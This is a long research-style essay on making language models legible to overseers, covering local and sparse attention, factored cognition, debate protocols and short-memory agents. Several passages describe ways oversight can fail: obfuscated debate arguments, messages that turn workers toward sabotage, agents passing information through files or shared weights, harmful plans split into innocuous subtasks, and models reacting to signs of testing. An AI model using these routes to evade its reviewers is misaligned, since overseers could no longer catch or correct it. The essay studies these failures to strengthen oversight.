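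Xiao goes further and concludes that depth does not help at all, but the formula behind this conclusion gives the strength of only a single route through the layers. In that formula, the influence of a token at distance d is at most proportional to (1 − α)^(d/W), which falls to 1% after about 2 windows if α is 0.9 and 1.5 windows if α is 0.95, however many layers there are. A signal that needs three hops can make them in any three of the 32 layers, which gives 4,960 routes, and their contributions add up. In the toy case, about 31% of the final state comes from more than two windows back and about 2% from more than four. Doubling the number of layers doubles the average distance, so the effective reach grows with depth, though it is still far shorter than 32 windows.

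### Why faint influence is not isolation

The toy case assumes that attention spreads evenly over the window. Trained attention often puts most of its weight on one relevant token instead, so a hop can carry that token's information almost undiluted. A later layer can also amplify a faint signal if nothing else uses the same direction in the model's internal numbers. When two answers are nearly tied, even a very small influence can determine which one the model gives.

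DeLise and Cromelin tested whether information remains available to a model after its source has left the window. They gave five open models a text containing a secret code followed by filler. Each model processed the text one token at a time, storing the keys and values of only the latest 512 tokens. They then asked for the code and compared the model's scores for four possible answers, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

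When the code had just become unreadable, the two small Qwen models chose correctly 32% and 47% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 82%, Mistral 7B 97% and Meta's Muse Glimmer 100%. In a harder version, an instruction specified which marker would precede the code, at least 512 tokens of filler came next, and the code then left the window too. Muse Glimmer averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three scored close to chance.

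These distances are short enough to fit Xiao's estimate, but the edge of the window still can't be treated as a barrier. The two best-performing models were also the only two whose published designs include local attention. This suggests that training with windows may teach a model to relay information, but the five models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

In the same experiment, DeLise and Cromelin also threw away the stored states and recomputed everything from the last 512 tokens of raw text. This did isolate the model from earlier text, since its accuracy on a code outside those tokens fell to about chance. A designer who needs a hard limit on what the model can see should therefore cut the text and clear the stored states rather than rely on the mask.

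### Global layers in current models

Most models with local attention also include layers with full, or global, attention, so they aren't designed to be local as a whole. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) describes the gpt-oss design as alternating between 128-token windows and full attention. Muse Glimmer has three local layers for every global one and Google's Gemma 4 has five, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*. The *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 36 local layers and 12 global ones for a 535-billion-parameter model that the Marin project released in November 2026.

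A single global layer connects every position directly to everything before it. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), the first layer uses full attention, so each local layer above it works on states that may already contain information from all the preceding text.

In a model that mixes full-attention layers with more efficient ones, someone tracing how a distant passage affected an answer could start with the full-attention layers in the middle of the network. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, trained small models that alternated the two kinds of layer. Some of the efficient layers used local attention and others kept a running summary of earlier text. Limiting the efficient layers to about 2,048 tokens barely affected how well the models predicted long documents, but limiting the full-attention layers made predictions much worse. The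 researchers also trained a simple classifier on each layer's states to identify a phrase hidden far back in the text. Its accuracy rose almost exclusively at full-attention layers in the middle of the network. The models had about 217 million parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Qiao and colleagues also found that wide windows slow the learning of long-range retrieval. If the local layers already supply enough context to predict most words, training does little to push the global layers to retrieve information from further back. Training pushes them to do so more when the windows are narrow. Narrowing the local windows in a mixed model may therefore strengthen long-range connections elsewhere in the model.

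### What purely local attention costs

Limiting attention to a short window hardly affects performance on short tasks. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, switched models trained with full attention to a 64-token window that included four attention sinks, without retraining them. The models kept 99% of their average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics problems, where they had to write out a solution, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 50.8% to 2.7%. A 512-token window brought it back to 49.2%, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which originally scored 75.6%, recovered only to 41.7%.

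Training with the window helps. In *Prefix Sliding*, models with 8,192-token windows scored 35.8% on a 2025 mathematics competition, about the same as the 34.2% with full attention. Models with 2,048-token windows scored 27.7%, and their solutions averaged 47,643 tokens instead of 19,158, which gave people more than twice as much reasoning to read.

Limiting which words a transformer can connect most weakens its ability to find a specific detail in a long text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) reports tests in which models with 3 billion parameters had to retrieve a pass-key hidden in a long document. The attention windows were about 8,000 tokens wide.

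| Length of text | Share of text inside one window | Local attention in every layer | Five local layers per global layer | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16K | 50% | 50% | 93% | 100% |
| 32K | 25% | 26% | 88% | 100% |
| 64K | 12.5% | 13% | 69% | 100% |
| 128K | 6.3% | 7% | 21% | 99% |

The purely local model's scores almost exactly match the share of the text inside one window, as they would if it always found the key in the last window and never found it elsewhere. Nominally, two or three layers would have been enough to reach back 16,000 tokens. *INTRA* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B with 4,096-token windows in all 32 layers. It scored 100% on texts of 4,000 tokens and 11.1% on texts of 32,000 tokens, where one window covers about 12.5% of the text.

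In these tests, purely local models lost nearly all the benefit of distant text, while DeLise and Cromelin's results show that some information still gets past the window. This is a poor tradeoff for legibility, because the model becomes unreliable at using distant information and a person still can't rule out that it used some.

Models that mix full-attention and local layers avoid most of the performance loss, though they may need other changes to do so. In *InfiX-V1*, replacing three out of four full-attention layers with local ones reduced performance, and the developers recovered it by giving the local layers more key and value heads and longer keys. These additions make sense for speed, but they give a person more to follow.

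### Removing attention links after training

Local attention removes links according to distance, whether or not they matter. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead let training decide which links an existing model can do without. Their method puts a gate on every link, or "edge", between two tokens:

Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), otherwise 0

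outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ × softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) × vⱼ

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The gates are necessary because softmax never produces an exact zero, so a penalty on ordinary attention weights would leave many tiny weights through which information could still flow.

Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, added up over all layers, on the condition that the model's prediction loss stays at or below a limit τ. The loss measures how little probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next. To enforce the condition, the researchers combine the two goals into one quantity:

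E[open gates] + λ(loss − τ)

Training adjusts the model to minimize this quantity and adjusts λ to maximize it. When the loss is above τ, λ grows and accuracy gets more weight; when the loss is below τ, λ shrinks and closing gates gets more weight. The method therefore keeps removing links until removing more would hurt predictions too much, so nobody has to choose the number of links in advance.

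Draye and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and OLMo-7B, with 7 billion. On average, GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. For GPT-2, that is fewer than one open edge per token in each attention head. They allowed the loss to rise slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo-7B, and describe performance as preserved. OLMo-7B's increase means that it gives the correct next word about 4% less probability than before, on a geometric average. It kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks.

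The researchers tested whether the models had become easier to follow by looking for circuits, the sets of internal parts responsible for a particular behaviour. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated string of letters. They ran it on the correct prompt and on an altered one that led to a different answer, swapped the internal values of one part at a time, and ranked the parts by how much each swap changed the result. Then they counted how many of the top-ranked parts it took to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right letter. Across tasks, the circuits in the sparse models had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between parts.

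The remaining edges give an incomplete map. A closed gate blocks a token's content, but softmax in the formula above still runs over all the tokens, so the blocked token can still change the weights on tokens with open gates. The pattern of open gates also depends on the input, so training encourages sparsity but the architecture does not guarantee it. The sequences were only 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo-7B, far shorter than the documents people now give to language models. The simple circuit also belongs to the post-trained model, and the original may have produced the same answer in a more complicated way.

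### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) cut connections at a finer level. When the weight between two units is zero, no signal passes directly from one to the other. The team trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually lowered the number allowed. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activity so that about a quarter of the units at each point had nonzero values. Earlier designs such as softmax linear units restrict only this activity and leave the weights dense.

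The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, using a second round of training to determine which units to delete. They deleted a unit by freezing it at its average value over the training data, a method called mean ablation, so that it no longer carried information about the current input. The remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

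When sparse and dense models had the same overall prediction loss, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, deleting only the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact, and performance on the task collapsed. Mean ablation therefore suggests that the circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the task, though Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the test is imperfect and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

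The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to fit in a small diagram. In an early layer, one unit detects that a token is a quotation mark and another registers which kind. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit as its key to find the opening mark, and the second as its value to copy the kind of mark to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages a "bracket detector" over all the preceding text, and a higher average indicates a nested list. Knowing this makes it possible to predict mistakes. A very long nested list should dilute the average, and unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should raise it. Both tricks fooled the full sparse model, and the long list also fooled dense models of similar ability. Each of the three circuits that the team studied closely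 took a researcher about a day to explain.

In a model of fixed total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and easier to follow but makes predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes circuits smaller and predictions better, because the nonzero weights can go in more places. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Scattered zeros save little time on chips built to multiply full matrices. The researchers conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

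They propose using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal values into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. The effect was weaker in a second task. They suggest that a sparse model might be affordable if it were trained only on a narrow but important set of cases, such as deception.

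### What a single connection can carry

The 100-fold and 16-fold reductions are not comparable because Draye and colleagues count edges between whole components, such as attention heads, while Gao and colleagues count individual weights. This matters for legibility because the two kinds of connection carry very different amounts of information.

Each open attention edge carries a vector, a list of numbers (64 per head in GPT-2) that can describe a word's meaning, its grammatical role and much else at once. An arrow from one word to another shows that the first affected the second but not what it contributed. BagNet's heatmaps have the same limitation. Draye and colleagues partly address this by combining sparse attention with transcoders, separately trained networks that break down a model's internal values into features a person can try to name. With fewer active heads, it is easier to see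 which head carried one feature's influence to another, but the explanation then also depends on how accurate the transcoder is.

A connection in a weight-sparse model only multiplies one number by one weight, which leaves much less room for hidden content, but that number can still mean more than "present" or "absent". The bracket circuit stores the depth of a list in the size of a single value, so recording only whether that unit was active would miss how the circuit works. In more complicated tasks, Gao and colleagues found that concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other jobs. The bracket circuit's units have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

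*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests the idea on individual weights, without choosing a task first. It covers Gao and colleagues' coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the study's checks, a much larger fraction than in the dense ones. This supports the original finding on a second kind of text, but all these models are tiny by current standards, and explaining single weights is easier than explaining what thousands of them do together.

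## Dividing a question among workers who each see only a part

Cutting attention links or weights limits what the parts of one network can exchange. A designer can also leave the network unchanged and limit what each worker in a larger system receives. Factored cognition does this by giving each worker, whether a person or a model, only one self-contained part of a question. Each worker's thinking may still be opaque, but workers can communicate only in writing, so a reader can follow what they tell each other.

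### Trees of questions

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. The copies add 25 hours of work. If every copy can call on 100 more, the 10,100 helpers contribute 2,525 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, though no one works for more than 15 minutes.

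In the design from Ought's 2018 talk, each worker gets a workspace with a question, a scratchpad and a budget. The worker can answer, take notes, or use part of the budget to ask a sub-question, which opens a new workspace for someone else. Answers pass back up the resulting tree of workspaces. Some questions, such as why a character in a novel crashes a car, depend on material too long to paste into a message. Messages can therefore contain pointers, which are references that a worker can open or pass on unopened.

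Small tasks looked easier to check because a reviewer can judge one without mastering the whole subject. The record also contains everything the worker received, so the reviewer can give the same task to someone else and compare the answers.

A full tree soon becomes too big to run. If each worker has 100 helpers, the sixth level alone has a trillion workspaces. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who sat on Ought's board, planned to avoid this with iterated distillation and amplification: train a model to imitate the answers of a small tree, use copies of that model as the workers in the next tree, and repeat. Because the model learns only the tree's answers, a reader can follow the latest round of delegation but not the reasoning in earlier rounds.

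### Showing an overseer only small messages

Even a careful worker might read something that makes them behave worse. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano calls any series of messages an "attack" if it makes a worker stop cooperating. One example would be a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Asking ten workers instead of one doesn't help if the same argument convinces them all. Christiano proposed breaking every question into pieces so simple that none of them could contain an attack.

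That requires a measure of simplicity, and Christiano suggests:

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

Here k(Q) is the complexity of question Q, and μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person choosing questions at random would choose it. The more likely a question is to be chosen, the simpler it is. "When did this happen?" is simpler than a question about the causes of the Great Depression because it also comes up in many other inquiries. If a question has 16 parts, a part is simpler than the whole as long as nobody who sees that part could guess the original question with probability above 1/32. Christiano does not think this is the right definition but expects that someone can find a better one.

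People could test the simplest questions directly. Christiano estimated that ten people could write about two million test questions a year, and that a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

Such a limit allows only very short messages. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 100 million two-word messages, although messages in predictable English could be somewhat longer. Someone could in principle write down the right response to every permitted message and replace the overseer with a lookup table. The overseer therefore can't use any skill that people can't spell out as explicit steps.

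Translation is one such skill, since many people can translate a French sentence without being able to explain how. Under this proposal, no translator would see the whole sentence. Christiano accepts that translations would get worse, and that the system might just recommend a dictionary. He hopes it could still learn to make good use of outside expertise, including human translators.

Some perceptual tasks may divide better than translation. Christiano played an informal game in which two debaters argued about what an image showed. They moved from claims about a cat's pointy ears to claims about lines and angles, and finally to a single pixel that a judge could check. Each exchange was easy to read, but the full case for "cat" would take very many exchanges.

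### A relay of programmers

From September to November 2018, Ought tested a rougher way of dividing work among human programmers. They solved puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require mathematical insight and a working program. Each puzzle would have taken one participant 20 to 90 minutes alone. Instead, the participants worked in a relay. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed both to someone who was new to the problem.

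The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems and solved four, working for 48 hours in total over 288 turns. They spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, within the range one person would have needed. But the turns were spread very unevenly across the problems. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five players, and one had 41 players.

Seeing each step does not help much if nobody has time to work out what it should be. The 41 players made substantial progress, but a bug in one line of code survived to the end and probably caused their failure. The line put the wrong value in a list that recorded which digits a number contained. Everyone who took over the code could see that line, but it was hard to understand the program well enough in ten minutes to notice the mistake.

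Shared notes grew messy too. One player recalled receiving a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that did not require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. AI agents that hand over notes between sessions have similar trouble.

The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at such puzzles. They had not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone, and their players might have developed better strategies with practice. They also couldn't tell how much the choice of problems, the teams or the software had affected the results. The experiment limited players' time more than what they could see, because every player could read the original problem and all the earlier notes.

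### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020), in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, describes an experiment that restricted what people saw. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim, whether true or false, with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who had not read the review rated the steps separately, and the whole claim was rejected if they found any step implausible.

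The analysis covers 24 true and 25 false claims, with 1,552 ratings of their 207 steps. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full set of steps, the method could accept 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones while rejecting the rest, for an accuracy of 69%.

However, the researchers chose the settings for that result after seeing the data. Those settings rejected a step whenever its most sceptical judge, roughly speaking, rated it below 23%. Two other settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55%, because judges disagreed widely about the same steps. The subclaims did not clearly help either, since trees that went straight from quotations to the main claim reached 65%.

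The researchers examined nine false claims that had passed under one of the settings, and in eight cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim said that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. In fact, the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert couldn't point this out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and no quotation stated what was missing.

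Other errors came from the restriction itself. In one case, quotations from a film review that called the activists "kids" and "brats" seemed to support the claim that they were in high school. The rest of the review made clear that they were older, but the clues were scattered and a rebuttal could contain only 200 characters. A person reading the whole review would have been much more likely to get this right.

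The same Ought employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, supplied both the claims and the supporting arguments, and some judges rated several steps of the same argument. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how stepwise judging goes wrong than of how often it works.

### Factored decomposition with a language model

Language models made it easy to run many isolated workers. In an early test, EleutherAI, an open research group, had GPT-3 evaluate mathematical functions defined in terms of one another. With one level of nesting, splitting the work into separate queries raised accuracy from 2.8% to 22.0%. With three levels, accuracy with splitting was only 0.9%, because every step had to be right. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 20 steps in a row right only 36% of the time.

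*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether isolation also makes written reasoning more faithful. One yes-or-no question in the test was "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?"

In the decomposition stage, the model reads the whole question and writes two subquestions, one for when each band formed. In the answering stage, the model receives "When was the band The Shins formed?" in a fresh context and answers 1996. It receives the question about Paramore in another fresh context and answers 2004. Neither context includes the comparison or the other band. In the recomposition stage, the model sees the original question again with both subquestions and their answers, and chooses "yes".

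For longer problems, a subquestion can refer to an earlier answer. To find out when a band's singer was born, the model might write "Who is the band's singer?" and "When was [answer 1] born?". Once it has the singer's name, it fills in the second question, revises the list of subquestions, and continues until it signals that it has enough information to answer.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with "chain-of-thought decomposition", in which the model writes and answers subquestions in a single context. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections, covering factual questions that take several steps to answer, school science and common misconceptions.

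| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncated reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corrupted reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy under biasing prompts (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The fall in accuracy is large compared with what reasoning had added. The same model scored 79.7% when it saw example questions and answered without any reasoning. Chain of thought raised that score by 6.3 points, while factored decomposition raised it by only 2.1. Some of the loss came from subquestions that made no sense without their context. The model sometimes repeated an unanswerable subquestion instead of rewording it.

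### What the faithfulness measures can show

To measure sensitivity to truncation, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and asked the model for an answer. They plotted how often this answer matched the one it gave with the full reasoning, against the share of the reasoning it had read. The score is the area between this curve and a line at 100%, so a higher score means that the model needed more of the reasoning to reach its final answer. Putting subquestions in a single context barely raised the score, which suggests that almost all the gain came from isolating the workers.

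For the corruption test, a separate run of the model put a mistake into one step. The model then rewrote everything after that step and answered the question. The score is the share of answers that changed. Decomposition in one context already scored 28.7%, so the question-and-answer format accounts for about four-fifths of the gain on this test.

Both tests measure how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. They can't show that the reasoning is complete, since an answer can also depend on something unstated. A score of 100% on the corruption test isn't the ideal either, because some mistakes shouldn't change the answer. If the mistake moves The Shins' founding from 1996 to 1997, the right answer is still "yes". A model can also notice a mistake and openly correct it in a later step, which lowers the score without making the reasoning less faithful. And if answers depend more on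 the subanswers, a wrong subanswer is more likely to make the final answer wrong.

The bias score averages two tests, and most of factored decomposition's improvement over chain of thought comes from one of them. In that test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with decomposition in one context and 9.2 with factored decomposition. In the other test, the correct choice in every worked example was "A". Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with chain of thought and rose by 2.1 with factored decomposition, a gain that Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute to noise.

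The researchers never saw the model mention either cue in its reasoning, so a drop in accuracy suggests that something unstated influenced the answer. But the test covers only cues that someone thought to plant, and it does not show where they took effect. A system could pass both tests and still respond to a person's name or to signs that it is being tested.

### Evidence from newer models

The model in these experiments shared its base with Claude 1.3 (2023) and was far weaker than today's models. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether isolation still improves these scores by as much. Researchers still use the same kind of test. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps in syntactic, logical and arithmetic problems and examines the model's internal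 states.

Recent work on capability suggests that dividing a task can still help. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini models generally did better when researchers led them through the subtasks than when they did the whole task on their own. They often did about as well with all the subtasks in one context as with each in a separate context. If this holds for other tasks, isolating the workers has little effect on accuracy once someone has divided the task well.

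Dividing the task well is a separate skill. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, could usually produce workable subquestions for multi-step questions, but weaker models were less dependable. Dividing a question doesn't supply facts that a model lacks, though it did help models indicate when they lacked them.

### Problems that may not divide

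Ought's talk gave the example of an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has already solved many easier ones and built up useful concepts and habits. A worker who sees the exercise for 15 minutes has none of this background, and it is unclear how notes could replace it.

The main reply is that a tree of workers can in principle solve any computable problem, since each worker can carry out one instruction of an algorithm and pass on the result. But someone still has to find the right algorithm, and it may be impossible to find by combining short pieces of work. Ought hoped workers could spend part of their budget asking how best to divide a problem before dividing it.

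Supporters of factored cognition also argue that its success might require huge, mostly automated trees, so a few dozen people failing at a puzzle is weak evidence against it. This is reasonable, but it makes the general hypothesis very hard to test. A designer can instead test whether a divided system does a particular job nearly as well as an undivided one. It is likely to do so when looking up separate facts, but less likely when judging the tone of a whole essay. In Ought's work with film reviews, the method rejected some true claims that rested on an impression built up over several paragraphs, which short quotations could not convey.

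### The part that divides the question

Factored decomposition hides the original question from the workers who answer the subquestions, but the model sees all of it during decomposition and recomposition. If a user writes "I think Paramore came first", the suggestion can't directly affect a worker who is asked only about The Shins, but it can affect which subquestions the model writes, how it words them, and how it interprets the answers. This probably explains why a wrong suggestion still lowered accuracy by 9.2 points.

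Because the subquestions are in plain text, a reviewer can spot a loaded one. A subquestion that the model should have asked but didn't is harder to notice, and Ought's judges were bad at noticing missing evidence. In small-message oversight, no single worker has to take in the whole question, even to divide it, but this reduces capability, as described above.

Another weakness of recomposition is that a model can ignore the subanswers and answer from memory if it already knows when the bands formed. This matters more as models get better at solving problems without written steps. A simple check is to swap the two dates, so that the record puts The Shins in 2004 and Paramore in 1996. A model that relies on the record will then answer "no". Designers can also train a model to answer from its reasoning alone.

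A designer can test the division itself by adding a misleading suggestion to the original question and comparing the resulting subquestions with those produced without it. If they differ by more than the subquestions from two runs without the suggestion, the suggestion is affecting the division.

### Obfuscated arguments

A tree can go wrong even if every worker behaves sensibly. Christiano imagines one worker describing what a user wants and another working out which behaviour best fits that description. Each task sounds harmless, but together they produce a plan for single-mindedly satisfying the description, even though it may be mistaken.

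A dishonest participant can exploit this difficulty. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates in which two people argued for different answers in front of a judge. The debaters split their arguments into subclaims and pursued one disputed subclaim at a time until it was simple enough to judge. The dishonest side could often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, which both debaters knew to be wrong but in which neither could find the error.

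They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has published. A quick test proves that it has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks a number X, and asserts that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then split either claim into claims about smaller ranges, and almost every range that anyone checks will contain no factors.

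In this example, the honest debater could point out that factoring is known to be hard. The physics arguments had no similar sign of difficulty, and Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. To construct one, a debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the overall answer is right but has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues for it and repeats the process. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge cannot identify the dishonest ones by their length.

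Random checks are unlikely to find a single flaw in a long argument. If one of 1,000 steps is false, checking 50 at random finds the false step only 5% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They expected this to limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

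### Rules that penalise fragile arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they continue with that subclaim until a person can judge what remains.

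Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and by at most 1 point after another such split. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so hiding the flaw earns her very little.

The catch is that Bob can also defeat correct arguments if they are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define how stable an argument has to be with a number, ρ. If each subanswer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, then:

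probability that the overall answer changes ≤ ρ × ε

This has to hold for every ε, however the errors are correlated. Suppose we judge whether a drug works by what most studies find, and two-thirds of them find that it does. To reverse the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of those in favour. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to flip, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be true is much more fragile. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being the wrong one, but the argument always fails, so ρ is 100.

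If the only available arguments for a true claim are fragile, the method rejects the claim, which the researchers regard as erring on the side of safety. Their guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions. The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects the original definition of stability, which had led to an error in the main theorem.

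In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too fragile. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using calculated probabilities, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of the studies support her, Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false subclaim. If she claims that 50 out of 99 do, a single false subclaim could decide the outcome, and Bob might have to check all 50.

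With three rounds of splitting and a ρ of 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 (1/4³) chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate about 190 times raises that chance to 95%. If each split had 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would mean judging 970,299 of them. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

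Both results assume that people judge the final, simplest claims correctly. Ought's judges often disagreed about a single step and failed to notice when evidence was missing, so a real system would also need better judges or simpler steps. Ought's rule was to reject a claim if any step failed, which is fragile because one wrong step overturns the verdict. A person can check every step when there are four, but for thousands, the results suggest combining subanswers so that each conclusion rests on many independent pieces of evidence. A false conclusion would then require most of that evidence to be wrong, so spot checks would be much more likely to expose it.

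## Agents with short memories

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, with tools such as a web browser or a command line, until it finishes a task. Everything the agent reads and writes normally stays in one context. A designer can instead give each call only a small part of this history. This resembles Ought's relay of programmers, except that the designer can limit what information each call receives as well as how long it works.

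### How a long task fits into short contexts

In one common design, a coordinator splits up a task, sends each of several helpers a written instruction and gets a short report back. If a helper reads 50 web pages and returns a paragraph, the coordinator never sees the pages. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives the maximum number of reports a coordinator can read as W/m, where W is its context length and m is the length of each report, both in tokens. A 200,000-token context fits 100 reports of 2,000 tokens or 1,000 reports of 200 tokens, but the shorter reports leave out far more.

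In another design, the program clears the context between stages. Before each stage ends, the agent writes a note about what it has done and what remains, and the next stage starts with the original task and this note. In the strictest version, each call receives the current state of the task, makes one change and returns the new state.

As with divided questions, a reviewer can read every message, and can also replay a call with an edited note to see what changes. The reviewer still can't see unwritten reasoning within a call or the effects of shared training. Calls to the same model use the same weights, so two of them can follow the same strategy without exchanging messages.

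Files and tools also carry information between calls. A coding agent that starts afresh in the same folder can read the comments, file names and test results that earlier calls left there. The notes are a complete record of what passed between calls only if the agent has no other way to pass information.

### The case for supervising the process

Ought's safety argument for factored cognition also applies to agents with short memories. If a harmful plan needs many calls, the agent would have to carry it from one call to the next in its notes, where a reviewer could find it.

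Ought later made a broader argument for limiting memory. If developers train a whole system on whether people approve of its final output, they may reward a system that merely produces what its judges like as much as one with the right aims. Ought proposed supervising the process instead. Developers would build the system from parts with small, well-understood jobs, check each part's work, and avoid training all the parts together on the final result. Limiting each part's memory and computation would also limit how much hidden knowledge it could hold. A few hidden facts in a model are less worrying than the ability to develop a branch of science its overseers can't follow. Ought expected some end-to-end training to remain but thought reducing it would still help.

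Critics replied that the parts could themselves have the wrong aims, and that a system of well-behaved parts could still pursue the wrong goal very effectively. Christiano's example of harmless subtasks that add up to a harmful plan illustrates the second problem. Short memories also don't prevent harm that an agent can do in a single call, such as deleting a database.

### A million moves without an error

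*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gave every step of a very long task to a separate model call. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. The reasoning models of 2025, working in a single context, usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

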